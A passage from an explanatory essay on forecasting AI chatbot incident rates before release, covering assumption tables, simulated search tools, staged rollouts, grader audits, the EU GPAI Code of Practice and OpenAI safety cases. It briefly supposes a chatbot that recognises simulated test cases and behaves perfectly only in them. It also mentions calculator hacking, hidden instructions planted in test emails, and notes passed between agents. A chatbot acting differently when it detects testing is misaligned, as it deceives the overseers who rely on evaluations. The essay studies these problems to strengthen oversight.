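The limit is five times the forecast, so the decision changes only if the forecast is too low by more than a factor of five. If it is too low by a factor of 1.5, the typical size of error that Williams and colleagues found, the real rate is 3 and the developer can release the chatbot. If it is too low by a factor of 21, like the forecast for calculator hacking, the real rate is 42. The decision therefore depends on which size of error this category is prone to. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the 21-fold error, and otherwise the forecast is right. The expected rate is then 6, which is below the limit, but the developer still shouldn't release the chatbot, because a 10% chance of exceeding the limit is twice what it decided to accept.

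The developer lists its assumptions to find out where a large error could come from. In the simulation, the chatbot has 1 incident per 100,000 replies in English and 26 per 100,000 in a rarer language, which accounts for 4% of requests.

| Assumption | How it might fail | Real rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People will make similar requests | The rarer language grows to 20% of requests | 6 |
| The chatbot behaves as it would in real use | It recognises half of the simulated cases and behaves perfectly in them | 4 |
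| The grader finds every incident | It finds only half | 4 |
| The simulated search tool works like the real one | It hides 20 of every 21 incidents | 42 |

Only the last failure would break the limit by itself. But if the other three happened together, they would multiply the forecast by 12 and produce a rate of 24. The developer shouldn't simply assume the worst of everything, however. The committee gives the example of a machine with 15 parts, each with a failure probability between 0.2% and 0.7%. If any failed part stops the machine, the machine's failure probability could be anywhere from 3% to 10%. If the parts' probabilities are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere in their range, the uncertainty is much smaller. (The committee gives 6% to 7%, but the calculation comes out nearer 5.5% to 7.6%.)

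If each of the first three failures in the table has an independent 10% chance, the chance that they combine to break the limit is only about 2%, because the rarer language has to grow and at least one of the other two assumptions also has to fail. But the failures may well be connected. A grader that works well in English may miss more incidents in the rarer language, so growth in that language could also make the grader less accurate. If these two failures always happened together, the chance of breaking the limit would be 10%. The developer therefore has to test the grader in the rarer language as well as testing the search tool.

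A developer can test the simulated search tool before release by using it to replay the current chatbot's conversations with the current chatbot. Suppose the simulation predicts 2 incidents per 100,000 replies for the new chatbot, and the current one has 6 in real use. If the simulation gives 4 for the current chatbot, it is too low by a factor of 1.5, and the forecast for the new one should rise from 2 to 3. If it gives 0.3, it is too low by a factor of 20, and the corrected forecast is 40. This correction assumes that the simulation's faults affect both chatbots equally, which may be wrong if the new one searches differently. But a result of 0.3 would still be enough reason not to base a release on the original forecast.

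Suppose the simulation passes this check and the developer records a corrected forecast of 3, with the current chatbot's rate of 6 as the baseline. The developer deposits both numbers with a registry, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, along with the rule for comparing them. If the observed rate is 4, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.33 and the baseline by 1.5. The forecast would be slightly more accurate than the baseline in this one comparison, but the developer would need many more comparisons to say how often the method makes large errors.

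The developer can limit the damage from a bad forecast by releasing the chatbot to a few users first. Suppose it will stop the release if the first 10,000 replies contain two or more incidents. It then has a 92% chance of stopping if the true rate is 42 incidents per 100,000 replies, and only about a 4% chance of stopping unnecessarily if the rate is 3 per 100,000. At the higher rate, there would be about four incidents on average before it stopped, if it grades all 10,000 replies before deciding. This stage is too small to reliably detect a rate just above the limit, because at 12 per 100,000 the developer would stop only about a third of the time. If it then ran a second stage of 100,000 replies and stopped at seven or more incidents, it would stop 95% of the time at 12 per 100,000 and about 3% of the time at 3 per 100,000.

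These calculations assume that incidents are independent and that the grader finds them all. The committee warns that a slow stopwatch would bias every measured drop time in the same direction. Similarly, a grader that misses incidents makes every observed rate too low. If it finds only one incident in five, an observed rate of 3 means a real rate of 15. The developer should therefore ask people who haven't seen the forecast to grade some of the replies, and mix known incidents into their sample to see how many they find.

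Finally, the developer can calculate one of the forecast's limits. If *s* is the rarer language's share of requests, the simulated rate is 1 + 25*s* per 100,000. After multiplying by 1.5 to correct for the simulation's error, the rate reaches 10 per 100,000 when *s* is about 23%. The developer might therefore declare that the forecast expires when the share passes 20%, when the search tool changes, or after three months, in case something changes that nobody is tracking.

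### What current rules and commitments ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, includes a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it recognise that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with a simpler method. They may therefore have to do more as methods such as simulated deployment improve.

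The Code asks for evaluations with external validity, which in research generally means that a result also holds outside the conditions of the study. That is the right aim, but a claim of external validity needs the same details as a claim of validation.

Companies must also submit a report on a model's risks before release and update it as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that they commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, and that what they learn from monitoring after release should inform their analysis. These duties cover several parts of the procedure, but none requires a developer to record a numerical forecast and a baseline before release, or to publish how accurate each turned out to be. A developer could therefore estimate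 the likelihood of one outcome but monitor a different one, and never check the estimate against what happened.

The Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, with some exemptions. According to the same article, one exemption applies if a company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on similar benchmark scores. Similar scores are a weak basis for an exemption because systems that share them can behave very differently, as the copies of BERT and the warm chatbots did.

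*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

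The guidelines in that post cover only training, not deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They therefore don't require a forecast of how a system will behave after release. They do recommend tracking whether a system recognises tests, and setting thresholds that would block it. This would help with the second assumption in the table if the developer doesn't rely only on the system saying it is being tested.

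In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that it requires a safety review before a system moves from research to internal use, and again before release. A safety case would be a natural place to record a forecast and its assumptions. A reviewer could check each assumption before release and return to the document once the results came in.

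### What the procedure costs

OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Delay also means that people wait longer for a better system that would help them. But the delay from a staged release depends on how many replies the service gives. A chatbot that gives a billion replies a day produces 100,000 in about nine seconds, so nearly all the delay comes from grading them and investigating failures. A small company with 1,000 replies a day would need more than three months to collect as many. That company could reasonably accept weaker evidence if an incident would do little harm, as V&V 40 allows for medical devices.

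Forecasts are harder to check when the data are private, because outsiders can't replay users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts from public conversations had a margin of error of about a factor of 11, so a forecast of 2 can't show that the real rate is below 10. An independent evaluator could check the forecasts inside the company without publishing anyone's conversations. The company could also publish the forecast, the baseline, the number of incidents observed and the sample sizes. This would reveal very little about any user and let outsiders build a track record of the forecasts.

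Some predictions concern outcomes that are too dangerous to wait for. Parker's example is predicting how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists can test their model on other materials released elsewhere, but success there only weakly supports the prediction if the land around the reactor is more complicated. A developer can likewise plant hidden instructions in test emails, or a note from one agent to others in an isolated test, but the results are also weak support if real attackers or agents behave differently.

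If people can reverse the failures, limited use can reveal the ones that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a system trained for long tasks. The system failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

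If even one incident would be intolerable, a developer can't use a staged release to measure how often incidents happen. The developer would have to make the incident impossible, or much less harmful, through limits that engineers can check separately, such as an email tool that can only save drafts. If the developer can't do that and has no other good evidence that the rate is low enough, it shouldn't release the system with the ability that could cause the incident.
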